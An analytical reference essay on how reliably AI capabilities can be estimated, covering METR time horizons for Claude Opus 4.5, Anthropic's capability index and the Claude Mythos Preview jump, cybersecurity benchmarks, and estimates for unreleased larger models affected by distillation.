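In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, a penalty that made every fitted curve a little too flat. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. A 20% reduction would bring Opus 4.5's horizon from 320 minutes down to 256, between the two adjusted estimates. A reduction of less than about 17% would leave it above both.

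METR also tried several alternative curves, and the reasonable ones lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Counting every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowered them by 10 to 15%. These reductions overlap, so they can't be added together, and METR found that most reasonable choices gave estimates within its existing intervals. Still, the effects of these choices mostly support the commenter's view.

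The revised 80% horizons support the opposite view. On the old tasks, the horizon rose only from 21 minutes for Opus 4 to 27 for Opus 4.5. On the larger new suite, it rose from 17 minutes to 42, about 2.5 times as long. The commenter had doubted the jump at 50% partly because there was no similar jump at 80%, but there was one on the larger suite.

### Whether the mix of tasks produced the jump

Some readers thought the high figure came from the particular tasks in METR's suite rather than a general gain in ability. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the suite had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models' horizons fell in 2025. The topics of those tasks are public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. One LessWrong commenter suggested that training on cybersecurity exercises and machine-learning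 code would raise it.

However, cybersecurity training is a poor explanation for Opus 4.5's result. Most of the two-to-four-hour tasks were about cybersecurity, and Opus 4.5 solved only about a quarter of them, compared with about half of the four-to-16-hour tasks. Whatever lengthened its horizon must have helped mainly on the longer tasks.

That pattern is still a problem for the measure, because METR's curve assumes that success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

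odds of success = (h/t)^β

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply the odds fall. Opus 4's success rate dropped from 80% to 50% when tasks became about four times as long. Opus 4.5's success rate dropped by the same amount only when tasks became almost 11 times as long, so its curve is much flatter.

When the curve is flat, a small change in success rate changes the horizon a lot. If Opus 4.5 had solved 45% of tasks around 289 minutes long instead of 50%, with the same slope, its horizon would have been 205 minutes, which is within the commenter's range. With a slope as steep as Opus 4's, the same drop would have lowered the horizon only to 236 minutes. The results on a few tasks could therefore explain the whole disagreement.

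The new suite gives some evidence that the gain from Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 was not due to a lucky mix of tasks. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, but the gain only fell from 3.4-fold to 3.2-fold. It would probably have shrunk more if a few unrepresentative tasks had produced it. But 155 tasks came from the old suite, some in revised form, and the additions came from a collection METR was already using. If the old suite favoured the kind of work Claude does well, the new one could too.

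The commenter who made the estimate also predicted that the mix of tasks would give Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 high 50% horizons. METR later measured 237 minutes for Gemini 3 Pro and 394 for GPT-5.2 on the new suite, compared with 214 for GPT-5. The prediction held up reasonably well, but real progress across the industry would also have produced high scores.

### What an interval this wide can settle

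By a rough calculation, the December measurement could barely distinguish a true horizon of 289 minutes from one of 200. The calculation assumes that METR's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with the width of its published interval. A result of 289 minutes is then only 1.2 times as likely if the true horizon is 289 as if it is 200. Someone who began by thinking the two values equally likely should end up 54% confident in the higher one. The January interval is narrower, but comparing 320 minutes with the adjusted estimate of 235 still gives only 59%, so people's beliefs about Opus 4.5 after seeing the results depended mostly on their earlier beliefs.

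In METR's January note on the measure's limits, a main author of the original time-horizon paper says they have "no idea" whether Opus 4.5's true horizon is 3.5 hours (210 minutes) or 6.5 hours (390 minutes). The lower figure is the top of the commenter's range.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than estimates of a single model's horizon, because a suite that is too easy for one model tends to be too easy for others. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticizes the intervals as too wide to separate models with obviously different abilities. A METR researcher replied that uncertainty about the task suite causes most of the width and that differences between models are generally significant. Both sides of the dispute over Opus 4.5 agree that it beat Opus 4, but they disagree about whether its horizon was roughly 2.2 to 2.4 times as long or 3.4 times as long. The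 data are much less able to settle the size of the gain than whether there was one.

### The same estimate on SWE-bench Verified

Scores on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repair, don't depend on human task times or fitted curves. Anthropic published scores for all four models at release.

| | Version 4 | Version 4.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 72.7% | 77.2% | 4.5 points |
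| Claude Opus | 72.5% | 80.9% | 8.4 points |

Adding Sonnet's gain to Opus 4's score gives an estimate of 77.0% for Opus 4.5, which is 3.9 points too low. Applying Sonnet's change in odds instead gives the same estimate. Assuming that Opus improved at Sonnet's rate over the longer interval between the Opus models raises the estimate to 78.9%, still two points too low.

The commenter's method puts Opus 4.5 ahead of schedule by 1.9 months when applied to Anthropic's scores. The commenter had instead used scores from a simple agent that gave every model the same basic tools, and found Opus 4.5 about a week behind on the same benchmark. The estimated time horizon would be 213 minutes if the model is 1.9 months ahead and 168 minutes if it is a week behind.

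Opus 4.5's score also depends on its effort setting. Kellogg's *Opus 4.5* describes an Anthropic chart on which the model scores about 75% at low effort, 78% at medium and 81% at high, all without extended thinking, a mode that gives the model more room to reason. The sibling estimate of 77% is close to the medium-effort score and about four points below the high-effort score. The chart has only one point for Sonnet 4.5, so readers can't compare the two models at each setting.

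At high effort, Opus 4.5 leads Sonnet 4.5 by 3.7 points in the headline scores, but *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* cites a lead of 4.3 points from Anthropic's effort comparison. Opus 4.5 used 48% fewer output tokens in that comparison, so longer output doesn't explain its lead.

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 had almost identical scores on SWE-bench Verified, so an estimate based on them puts Opus 4.5 nearly level with Sonnet 4.5. The two 4.5 models were far apart on some other tests. Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and Sonnet 4.5 scored 13.6%, a 3.8-fold difference in the odds of success, compared with 1.25-fold on SWE-bench Verified. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, Opus 4.5 scored 70, Sonnet 4.5 scored 63, and the older Opus 4.1 scored 59. These results suggest that Opus 4.5 gained more than Sonnet 4.5, which makes a horizon above 173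 minutes plausible, but they can't show whether it was closer to 200 or 289.

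## Claude Mythos Preview and the effect of adding a larger size

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model in a new tier above Opus, so there was no older model of its size to check its measurements against, as there was for Opus 4.5. It was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic kept it from general release. Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source projects access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software.

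The sibling estimate starts from the old large model's score, so it could not be used for Mythos Preview, which had no predecessor of its size. An outsider could only extend the trend of the Opus models or assume a score gap like that between two other sizes, such as Sonnet and Opus. The trend alone would have given too low an estimate. When Anthropic fitted a straight line to the capability index scores of its best models up to Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line. At the line's slope of 13.6 points a year, that is about five months of progress.

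### How Anthropic measured the change of pace

Anthropic's index is a modified version of the ECI that relies mostly on internal benchmarks. In April, it used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks. Few benchmarks and models appear in both Anthropic's data and the public data, so scores on the two indexes can't be compared directly.

To check whether progress has changed pace, Anthropic takes each model's best score across its effort settings and keeps only the models that set a new company record. It picks one of those models as a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the period before it and another to the period after, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 means progress sped up. Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The essay *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind the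 lowest and highest ratios, in points a year.

| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Both rows describe the same jump. They differ so much because a sudden jump has no slope of its own, and the method has to spread it over however much time has passed since the breakpoint. Roughly,

later slope = b + J/T

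where b is the old slope, J is the number of extra points from the jump and T is the time in years from the breakpoint to the new model. Suppose that b is 15 and J is 5.5. Opus 4.5 came out 134 days before the Mythos Preview announcement, which gives a later slope of 30 points a year. Opus 4.6 came out only 61 days before, which gives 48. If Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score a month later, the old trend would have risen by another 1.2 points in the meantime. That would have cut J to 4.3 and the second figure to 32.

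These numbers are simplified, and 48 points a year is well below Anthropic's 67.4. The essay has the same mismatch. Its estimated scores from Anthropic's graph, about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, also work out to 48 points a year, though it acknowledges that the reading may be off.

With the break at Opus 4.6, the later line also depends almost entirely on two models. If Mythos Preview's true score were 2 points lower, the slope of a line between them would fall by 12 points a year. An error of that size is quite possible, because few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely. In June, Anthropic put the 95% interval for its best version at 156.2 to 162.8.

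Anthropic tested the result by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index as of each earlier release, to see whether every new model appears to break from the trend when it first comes out. The upward bend remained, but its size varied considerably, and Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks.

### The case for faster progress

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* describes what would follow if the steeper line were real. The 8-point rise took two months and would previously have taken about six. The essay converts the steepest slope into METR's time horizon and gets about 87 hours for Mythos Preview, up from about 12 for Opus 4.6. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* instead used the correlation between horizons and Anthropic's index and got around 40 hours. According to Todd, the longest task in METR's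 suite takes 30 hours, so the suite couldn't show which conversion was better.

The essay treats an outlier as more likely than a lasting speedup. A speedup was still worth considering because AI models might already be accelerating the research that produces their successors. In an Anthropic survey, technical staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from using Mythos Preview. If its predecessors had brought similar gains, a steeper trend line would not be surprising.

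Anthropic rejected this explanation. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that AI had not given them significant help. It published no details, so outsiders can't check the claim. The survey result also can't explain Mythos Preview's own score, because any help the model gives researchers can only show up in later models. Anthropic also estimated that a fourfold gain in individual productivity would less than double the overall pace of research, because testing ideas also takes computing power.

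Todd doubts even the fourfold figure, because software engineers have greatly overestimated such gains before. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the true increase in labour productivity at about 1.6-fold. Todd estimates this would speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.2, far less than either ratio in the table.

### A larger model, as a one-time gain

Todd thought it more plausible that the jump was a fluke, that Anthropic was catching up with its competitors, or that it had increased its training compute by an unusually large amount. Such an increase brings future progress forward, but a company can't repeat it every two months. Mythos Preview cost customers about five times as much as Opus, so Todd thought it was probably about five times as large.

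Price is a weak guide to size, though. *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7* lists $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. In June, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards, to everyone. *Behold Mythos!* lists Fable 5 at $10 and $50, only twice the price of Opus, and notes that Anthropic didn't disclose the model's parameter count. If price were proportional to size, the new model would be less than half as large as Mythos Preview, even though it scored higher.

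The argument that size caused the jump can be written as a simple sum:

score = a + b × time + g × log(size)

Models of a given size improve over time, larger models score higher at a given time, and the two gains add up. So a developer that introduces a new top size gets a one-time gain even if its research is no faster than before, and progress then continues at the old rate from a higher level. Mythos Preview's 5.8 extra points amount to 2.5 points per doubling in size if it was five times as large as Opus, or 5.8 points per doubling if it was only twice as large.

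Unlike the faster-progress reading, this sum predicts that new Opus models will stay on the old line and that later Mythos models will follow a parallel line above it.

### No break on public benchmarks

Others doubted that there was anything to explain. *How good is Mythos?*, an essay from May 2026, uses Anthropic's published benchmark results and Epoch AI's code to estimate Mythos Preview's score on the public ECI. The first estimate was 160.35, about one month ahead of the trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. The estimate rose to 161.5, about two months ahead, after the author replaced SWE-bench Verified with the newer SWE-bench Pro and added a few other benchmarks. Anthropic's index, by contrast, put the model five to seven months ahead.

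Much of the disagreement comes from using different trend lines. Anthropic's graph shows only Anthropic's models, while the public trend follows the best models from every company. Anthropic had been behind on the public index, as Todd notes, so a large jump over its own earlier models could be a small advance over the industry's best. The public estimates still put Mythos Preview 5.2 to 6.3 points above Opus 4.6, which scored 155.2. At Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year, two months would account for only 2.3 points of that gain.

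The essay argues that only a comparison with other companies' models can show whether AI progress as a whole is accelerating. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz prefers to compare Claude models with each other. His comparison is better for estimating what a larger size adds, because it holds the developer constant. The public results are better evidence of whether the whole field had sped up, and they give little sign that it had.

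The estimate also depends on which benchmarks are included. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and other tasks in which a model acts on its own, while mathematics has more influence at the top of the public index. *How good is Mythos?* finds Mythos Preview roughly three months ahead of trend on SWE-bench Pro, 1.2 months ahead on the academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam and slightly behind GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. It adds that Mythos Preview may have memorised some SWE-bench Pro solutions. Removing that benchmark lowers the model's public ECI estimate by 0.9 points.

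All these leads also depend on the date used for Mythos Preview. The essay dates other models from their general release, but it dates Mythos Preview from its announcement, when only selected partners could use it. A later date would shrink the leads.

### Seven months ahead in cybersecurity

The jump was larger in cybersecurity, the field that led Anthropic to withhold the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index, using a modified form of Epoch's usual method. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

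A month earlier, *How good is Mythos?* had pooled the public cybersecurity results and found Mythos Preview less than one month ahead and roughly tied with GPT-5.5. Epoch AI attributes most of the difference to some early tests having used a weaker internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the version that Project Glasswing's members received in April. When the May essay appeared, no model had completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network attack run by the UK's AI Security Institute. The April version later completed it in three of ten attempts.

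Several of the early benchmarks were also too easy. On CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%, which the May essay cited as its strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI suspects the benchmark is essentially saturated, partly because some of its questions are faulty, so the close scores may hide a real difference. Newer, harder tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, accounted for much of the lead in the June index.

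These benchmarks mostly measure whether a model can exploit a known flaw. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering flaws in source code, and thought earlier models were already very good at finding them. Participating companies reported far more vulnerabilities after April, but Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, so the increase could come from spending as well as from a better model.

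Mythos Preview can defensibly be described as one to two months ahead on the public index and seven months ahead on the cyber index. An observer who used a general size gap to estimate its cyber abilities would therefore have set the estimate too low.

### Extending the gap from Sonnet to Opus

An outsider could still have tried a borrowed gap by assuming that the new tier stood as far above Opus as Opus stood above Sonnet. Anthropic has published results for all three sizes on one internal test, which measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Speedups multiply, so the estimate uses a ratio:

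Mythos Preview = Opus 4.6 × (Opus 4.6 / Sonnet 4.6)

Anthropic originally recorded speedups of 22.33 for Sonnet 4.6 and 30.09 for Opus 4.6. The estimate for Mythos Preview was 40.5 and its actual score was 42.42, so the method appears to have worked very well.

But the original runs had used different types of processor, which affected the results. In June 2026, Anthropic reran the test on a fixed type. Opus 4.6 hardly changed, at 30.75, but Sonnet 4.6 rose to 35.52 and Mythos Preview to 60.81. Because Sonnet now scored higher than Opus, the formula predicts a score of 26.6 for Mythos Preview, below Opus 4.6. Using the gap from the previous generation gives yet another estimate.

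| Pair that supplies the gap | Scores used | Opus divided by Sonnet | Estimate | Mythos Preview's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Original | 1.35 | 40.5 | 42.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Rerun | 0.87 | 26.6 | 60.8 |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | Original | 3.01 | 90.4 | 42.4 |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 | Rerun | 2.51 | 77.2 | 60.8 |

(The ratios and estimates are calculated.) With the more reliable scores, the latest pair gives an estimate less than half the true figure, and the older pair gives one that is 27% too high. The close match in the first row was luck. An outsider using Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 4.6 would not have found even that match, because the card mistakenly gave the model's speedup as 16.53, which leads to an estimate of 54.8.

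The same test shows why the effects of time and size need to be separated. Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, reached a speedup of 50.67 in the rerun. Mythos Preview's speedup was twice that of Opus 4.6 but only 1.2 times that of Opus 4.7. On a logarithmic scale, Opus 4.7 achieved almost three quarters of Mythos Preview's gain over Opus 4.6 without moving up a tier. This is only one test, and its results are erratic. Opus 4.8 fell back to 32.64 because it typically stopped after a single round of further improvements.

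On the public ECI, a gap borrowed from OpenAI's models does somewhat better. GPT-5 led GPT-5 mini by 4.1 points, and GPT-5.4 led its Mini by 7.2. Adding either gap to Opus 4.6's 155.2, plus 2.3 points for two months of progress, gives 161.6 or 164.7. The essay's estimates for Mythos Preview were 160.35 and 161.5, so the first gap works well and the second is three or four points too large. An observer in March could not have known which one to use.

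### What the next models showed

Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, beat Opus 4.6 on a number of benchmarks but fell short of Mythos Preview. On Anthropic's index it was only 1.0 point above the old trend. Mowshowitz took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was above the trend because of its extra size. This is suggestive, but Opus 4.7 came so soon after Mythos Preview that any general speed-up might not have reached it. Opus 4.8, released in late May, was also on the old trend, and Anthropic (2026) said it didn't advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview.

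Mythos 5, in June, was a better test of whether progress had sped up, because it was the next model in the new tier. Anthropic scored it at 161.3 and the best version of Mythos Preview at 158.9 on the same fit. That is a rise of 2.4 points in 63 days, or about 14 a year, close to the old slope. METR tested an early version and found results consistent with progress roughly on trend, though its tasks weren't hard enough to set an upper limit.

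Mythos 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic gave it 162.0 and put Mythos 5 at 159.5. Mythos 5's score was lower than in June because Anthropic refits the whole index whenever it adds models and benchmarks, so scores from different months shouldn't be mixed. The next table shows what each slope would have predicted, calculated by arithmetic from the previous Mythos model's score on the same fit.

| Points a year | Mythos 5, June | Mythos 5.1, September |
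|---|---|---|
| 15.5 | 161.6 | 163.0 |
| 28.8 | 163.9 | 166.1 |
| 67.4 | 170.5 | 175.0 |
| Anthropic's score | 161.3 | 162.0 |
| 95% interval | 157.3 to 165.4 | 158.2 to 169.0 |

The steepest slope clearly doesn't fit. The old slope comes closest in both columns, but the intervals are wide enough to also include 28.8 points a year. Anthropic concluded in September that the jump was probably a one-time event that shifted the whole trend line upward. Its scores support that conclusion but don't fully rule out a smaller speed-up.

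### Opus catches up

Opus 5, released in July, is harder to explain by size. Anthropic scored it at 162.1 and Mythos 5 at 161.3, a difference far too small to be meaningful. Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend. If Opus had stayed 5.8 points below the Mythos line, with six weeks of normal progress since Mythos 5, it would have scored about 157. That is nearly five points below its actual score and slightly below Anthropic's interval for it.

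Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, notes that Opus 5 cost half as much as Fable 5 and the same as Opus 4.7. If price indicates size, as the estimate that Mythos Preview is five times as large as Opus assumes, then Opus 5 reached Mythos level without being larger than Opus 4.7. But Opus 5 may in fact be larger, or it may have learned from a Mythos model's outputs.

Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's gains to advances by human researchers and didn't mention size. If those advances reached the largest model first and Opus a few months later, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 would stay on the old line and Opus 5 would leave it, as happened. The one-time shift would then be real, but the larger size would explain only part of it, or none of it if the largest model was just the first to get the new methods.

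Opus 5, which Anthropic hadn't deliberately trained on cybersecurity, still trailed Mythos 5 on ExploitBench. This benchmark awards up to 16 flags for successive steps towards a working exploit of a known flaw.

| Model | Average flags per attempt, with prompts to keep trying | Complete exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 10.80 | 132 |
| Opus 5 | 10.14 | 99 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.56 | 2 |
| Sonnet 5 | 4.18 | 0 |

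Opus 5 closed 87% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 in flags and 75% of the gap in complete exploits. On Anthropic's tests of AI research skills, Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 at speeding up low-level chip code and at a harder version of the model-training task, but worse at forecasting and at writing a compiler.

Sonnet did not catch up in the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 describes the model as the company's strongest Sonnet but less capable than its Opus and Mythos models, and Sonnet 5 scored below even Opus 4.8 on ExploitBench. By September, Anthropic put Opus 5 at 160.7, between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, with all three intervals overlapping. Someone estimating the next Mythos model from Opus 5 could have used either the spring gap between the two sizes, which was almost six points, or the summer gap, which was roughly zero.

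## Larger models that were never released: Claude 3.5 Opus, Gemini 3.5 Pro and GPT-6.1 Astra

Anthropic announced Claude 3.5 Opus in 2024 but never released it or published its scores. In 2026, Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Without a model's scores, outsiders can't check an estimate based on its smaller sibling, and how far they should trust the estimate depends partly on why the company held the model back. Outsiders could check their estimates for Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic published its scores, even though it kept the model from general release.

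Claude 3 came out in March 2024 in three sizes. When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, it promised Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Opus for later that year. In October it released 3.5 Haiku and an improved version of 3.5 Sonnet under the same name, but not 3.5 Opus. Understanding AI noted that the words "later this year" had disappeared from Anthropic's model page.

### The estimate for Claude 3.5 Opus

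Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* lists all three scores that the estimate needs. Each test below used the same settings for all three models. The last two columns are calculated from the scores.

| Test | Claude 3 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | 3.5 Opus by plain addition | 3.5 Opus by equal change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 40.4% | 59.4% | 50.4% | 69.4% | 68.7% |
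| MATH (mathematical problems) | 43.1% | 71.1% | 60.1% | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 73.0% | 92.0% | 84.9% | 103.9% | 96.0% |
| Anthropic's internal coding test | 21% | 64% | 38% | 81% | 80% |

For GPQA Diamond and MATH, the sums are

50.4 + (59.4 − 40.4) = 69.4

60.1 + (71.1 − 43.1) = 88.1

Working in odds hardly changes the GPQA estimate, which is near the middle of the range, but lowers the MATH estimate by five points. On HumanEval, plain addition gives a score above 100%.

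A score of 69% on GPQA Diamond would have been good but not outstanding by the end of 2024. *Scaling Laws*, an article by Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) for the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives scores on these questions of about 70% for people with doctorates and 78% for OpenAI's o1.

The estimate also depends on how Anthropic ran the test. *The Claude 3 Model Family* says GPQA scores varied so much between runs that Anthropic averaged ten. Anthropic also reported scores from a procedure in which the model saw five worked examples, answered each question 32 times and submitted its most common answer. With those scores, the estimate for 3.5 Opus rises to 77.7%, about level with o1.

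On some image tests, the estimate puts Claude 3.5 Opus slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For example, on questions about charts, Claude 3 Sonnet scored 81.1% and Claude 3 Opus scored 80.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.8%, so the estimate for 3.5 Opus is 90.5%. The 0.3-point gap probably reflects how little the two older models differed at reading charts more than it reflects 3.5 Opus's own ability.

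There was some reason to expect Sonnet's gains to carry over to Opus. Anthropic wrote that 3.5 Sonnet's gains in risk-related areas were consistent with the "incremental training and elicitation techniques" it had applied to the model (elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do). Such techniques can often be used on a larger model too.

But there is no result to compare with the 69% or the 83%. The next Opus, Claude Opus 4, came out in May 2025, 11 months after 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had those months to improve its methods, so a high score for Opus 4 wouldn't show that the estimate for 3.5 Opus was right.

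### Was it a failure or a teacher?

The reports of disappointing training runs in late 2024 covered Anthropic as well as OpenAI. Bloomberg wrote that the timetable for 3.5 Opus had slipped.

In December, Patel and colleagues disputed that 3.5 Opus had disappointed. Anthropic had finished training it, they wrote, and it "performed well" and scaled as it should. The company then used it to generate training data for Sonnet and to help judge Sonnet's answers during training. In their account, this produced the October version of 3.5 Sonnet, which was much better than the previous one but cost about as much to run, so Anthropic had little reason to sell the more expensive Opus. They gave no scores for 3.5 Opus, so even if they are right, its results could fall anywhere in a wide range.

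Another outside observer similarly said in January 2025 that Anthropic had apparently chosen to keep 3.5 Opus private and distil it into a Sonnet that was unusually capable for its size. The observer suspected that Google's cheap Flash models had a similar origin. The observer may have been repeating the SemiAnalysis account, so this shouldn't count as separate evidence.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contradicted the rumours later that month, writing in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the company had not trained 3.5 Sonnet "in any way that involved a larger or more expensive model". Willison connected this statement with rumours that Sonnet was distilled from another model. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* interpreted it as ruling out the use of training data from an unreleased Opus 3.5.

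It is less clear which version of 3.5 Sonnet Amodei meant, because there were two by then. He wrote that Sonnet was trained 9 to 12 months before his essay, or roughly February to April 2024. He also wrote that 3.5 Sonnet was released 15 months after GPT-4, in June 2024. Both dates fit the original version, but Patel and colleagues were writing about the October one.

Both accounts could be true if Anthropic trained the June version without any larger model and then used 3.5 Opus to improve it in the autumn. But Amodei's phrase "in any way" is broad, and he was also comparing DeepSeek's new model with Sonnet in January, when the October version was current, so a reader could reasonably take him to mean both versions.

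Amodei didn't mention 3.5 Opus in the essay. He did say that AI companies use some of their chips to train larger models that aren't ready yet or needed more than one attempt. He gave no examples, but a delayed Opus would fit that description.

Understanding AI argued that the reports differed less than they appeared to. Everyone seemed to agree that Anthropic had trained 3.5 Opus and decided not to release it, and to disagree only about why. The model could have been useful as a teacher model and still too weak to sell at a high price.

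The table uses the June scores, which Amodei's denial covers most clearly, so the uncertainty about October matters less for the estimate. An estimate from the October scores would be riskier because 3.5 Opus may have helped produce them.

### How distillation breaks the estimate

Amodei's essay also gives a made-up example of the kind of progress that the sibling estimate needs. A model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of some coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. Researchers then find a trick that halves the cost of reaching any given score, so 40% now costs $5 million and 60% costs $50 million. Models trained for $10 million and $100 million would each gain about six points (calculated from his figures), so someone who saw only the cheaper model improve could correctly predict the expensive one's gain.

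Distillation trains the small model on the large model's outputs, which improves only the small model and can make the estimate too high. In the made-up index scores from the start of this reference, the small model rose 6 points, from 140 to 146, and adding those 6 points to the old large model's 145 gave an estimate of 151 for the new one. Suppose 3 of the 6 points came from better methods that both sizes share, and the other 3 came from distillation. The new large model would then score 148, which is 3 points below the estimate.

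In this example, the student gained twice as much as its teacher because it started further behind. It gained the improvement in methods and also part of the advantage that the large model had from its size.

If the teaching were perfect, the new small model would score exactly as high as the new large one. The sibling estimate would then be

L_old + (L_new − S_old) = L_new + (L_old − S_old)

which is too high by the whole of the old size gap. On GPQA Diamond, that gap was 10 points. If 3.5 Sonnet had been a perfect copy of 3.5 Opus, both would have scored 59.4%, not 59.4% and 69.4%. On MATH, the figure for 3.5 Opus would fall from 88.1% to 71.1%. The truth could lie anywhere between these extremes, depending on how much teaching there was.

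A student model can even outperform its teacher. Patel and colleagues describe a common method called rejection sampling, in which a model writes many solutions to a programming task and the company keeps only those that pass the tests. If the teacher solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one working solution. The student trains only on the working solutions, so it may solve similar problems on its first try more often than the teacher does.

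It is just as easy to underestimate the benefit of making models larger. Suppose the company in the example releases its large model after all, and it scores 148 to the small model's 146. The old gap was 5 points. The gap narrowed because the large model was used to train the small one, which would otherwise have scored 143. The large model itself improved by exactly as much as the shared methods allowed, but people who compare only the two gaps will conclude that making models larger has stopped helping.

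Equal amounts of distillation in both generations still cancel out. But if a company distilled the old small model and not the new one, the estimate for the large model would be too low.

The teacher can also be the old large model. The student's gain is then weak evidence about the new large sibling, which may not even exist yet. Training on Claude 3 Opus's outputs can't fully explain 3.5 Sonnet's performance, because 3.5 Sonnet beat Opus on every reasoning, coding and vision benchmark in Anthropic's tables. Amodei's denial would also rule out any larger teacher, whether older or newer.

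### Gemini 3.5 Pro

In 2024, Google also released the mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro and the small Gemini 1.5 Flash without a successor to its largest model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Google said 1.5 Pro performed at a broadly similar level to 1.0 Ultra. In December, it said the small Gemini 2.0 Flash beat 1.5 Pro on key benchmarks.

When a new small model just matches the old large one, the sibling estimate becomes very simple. S_new equals L_old, so

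L_new = L_old + (L_old − S_old)

and the new large model should stand one old size gap above its predecessor. But a company in that position already has a cheap model as good as its previous best, and may feel less pressure to release an expensive one.

In 2026, Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro and kept releasing Flash models. Estimating 3.5 Pro's strength would require scores for a Flash model from the same generation, plus an older Flash and an older Pro tested the same way. The later Gemini 3.8 Flash is a poor substitute because its score may include improvements Google made after shelving 3.5 Pro.

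Even a rough guess at a larger Google model's strength from Gemini 3.8 Flash would depend on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash scores 73.8% on the software test DeepSWE, only 0.3 points behind OpenAI's flagship, but that on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where models work through a command line, it scores 19.1% to the flagship's 57.9%.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

GPT-6.1 Astra is a better subject for the estimate because the other three models, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, are public. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model at the time, in early September 2026. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol followed later that month, and GPT-6.1 Sol replaced it seven days later. OpenAI also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra but shelved it because of safety test results.

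Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol after just 7 days* (2026) compares the three public models on its general index and its coding agent index. Business Today's *OpenAI launches GPT 6.1 Sol with near Astra performance* reports score differences on DeepSWE and on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. The table gives scores in points above or below GPT-6 Astra, and the last column is calculated from the reported figures.

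| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | Estimate for GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | −5 | −1 | +4 |
| Coding Agent Index, maximum effort | −5 | −2 | +3 |
| Coding Agent Index, GPT-6.1 Sol at "xhigh" effort | −5 | +1 | +6 |
| DeepSWE | −6.4 | 0 | +6.4 |
| OSWorld 2.0 | −9.1 | −2.1 | +7.0 |

In all five rows, GPT-6.1 Astra's estimated score is 3 to 7 points above GPT-6 Astra's. The second and third rows use the same index and the same three models, but the estimated lead doubles when GPT-6.1 Sol's score is taken at xhigh effort instead of the maximum, because Sol happened to do better at xhigh.

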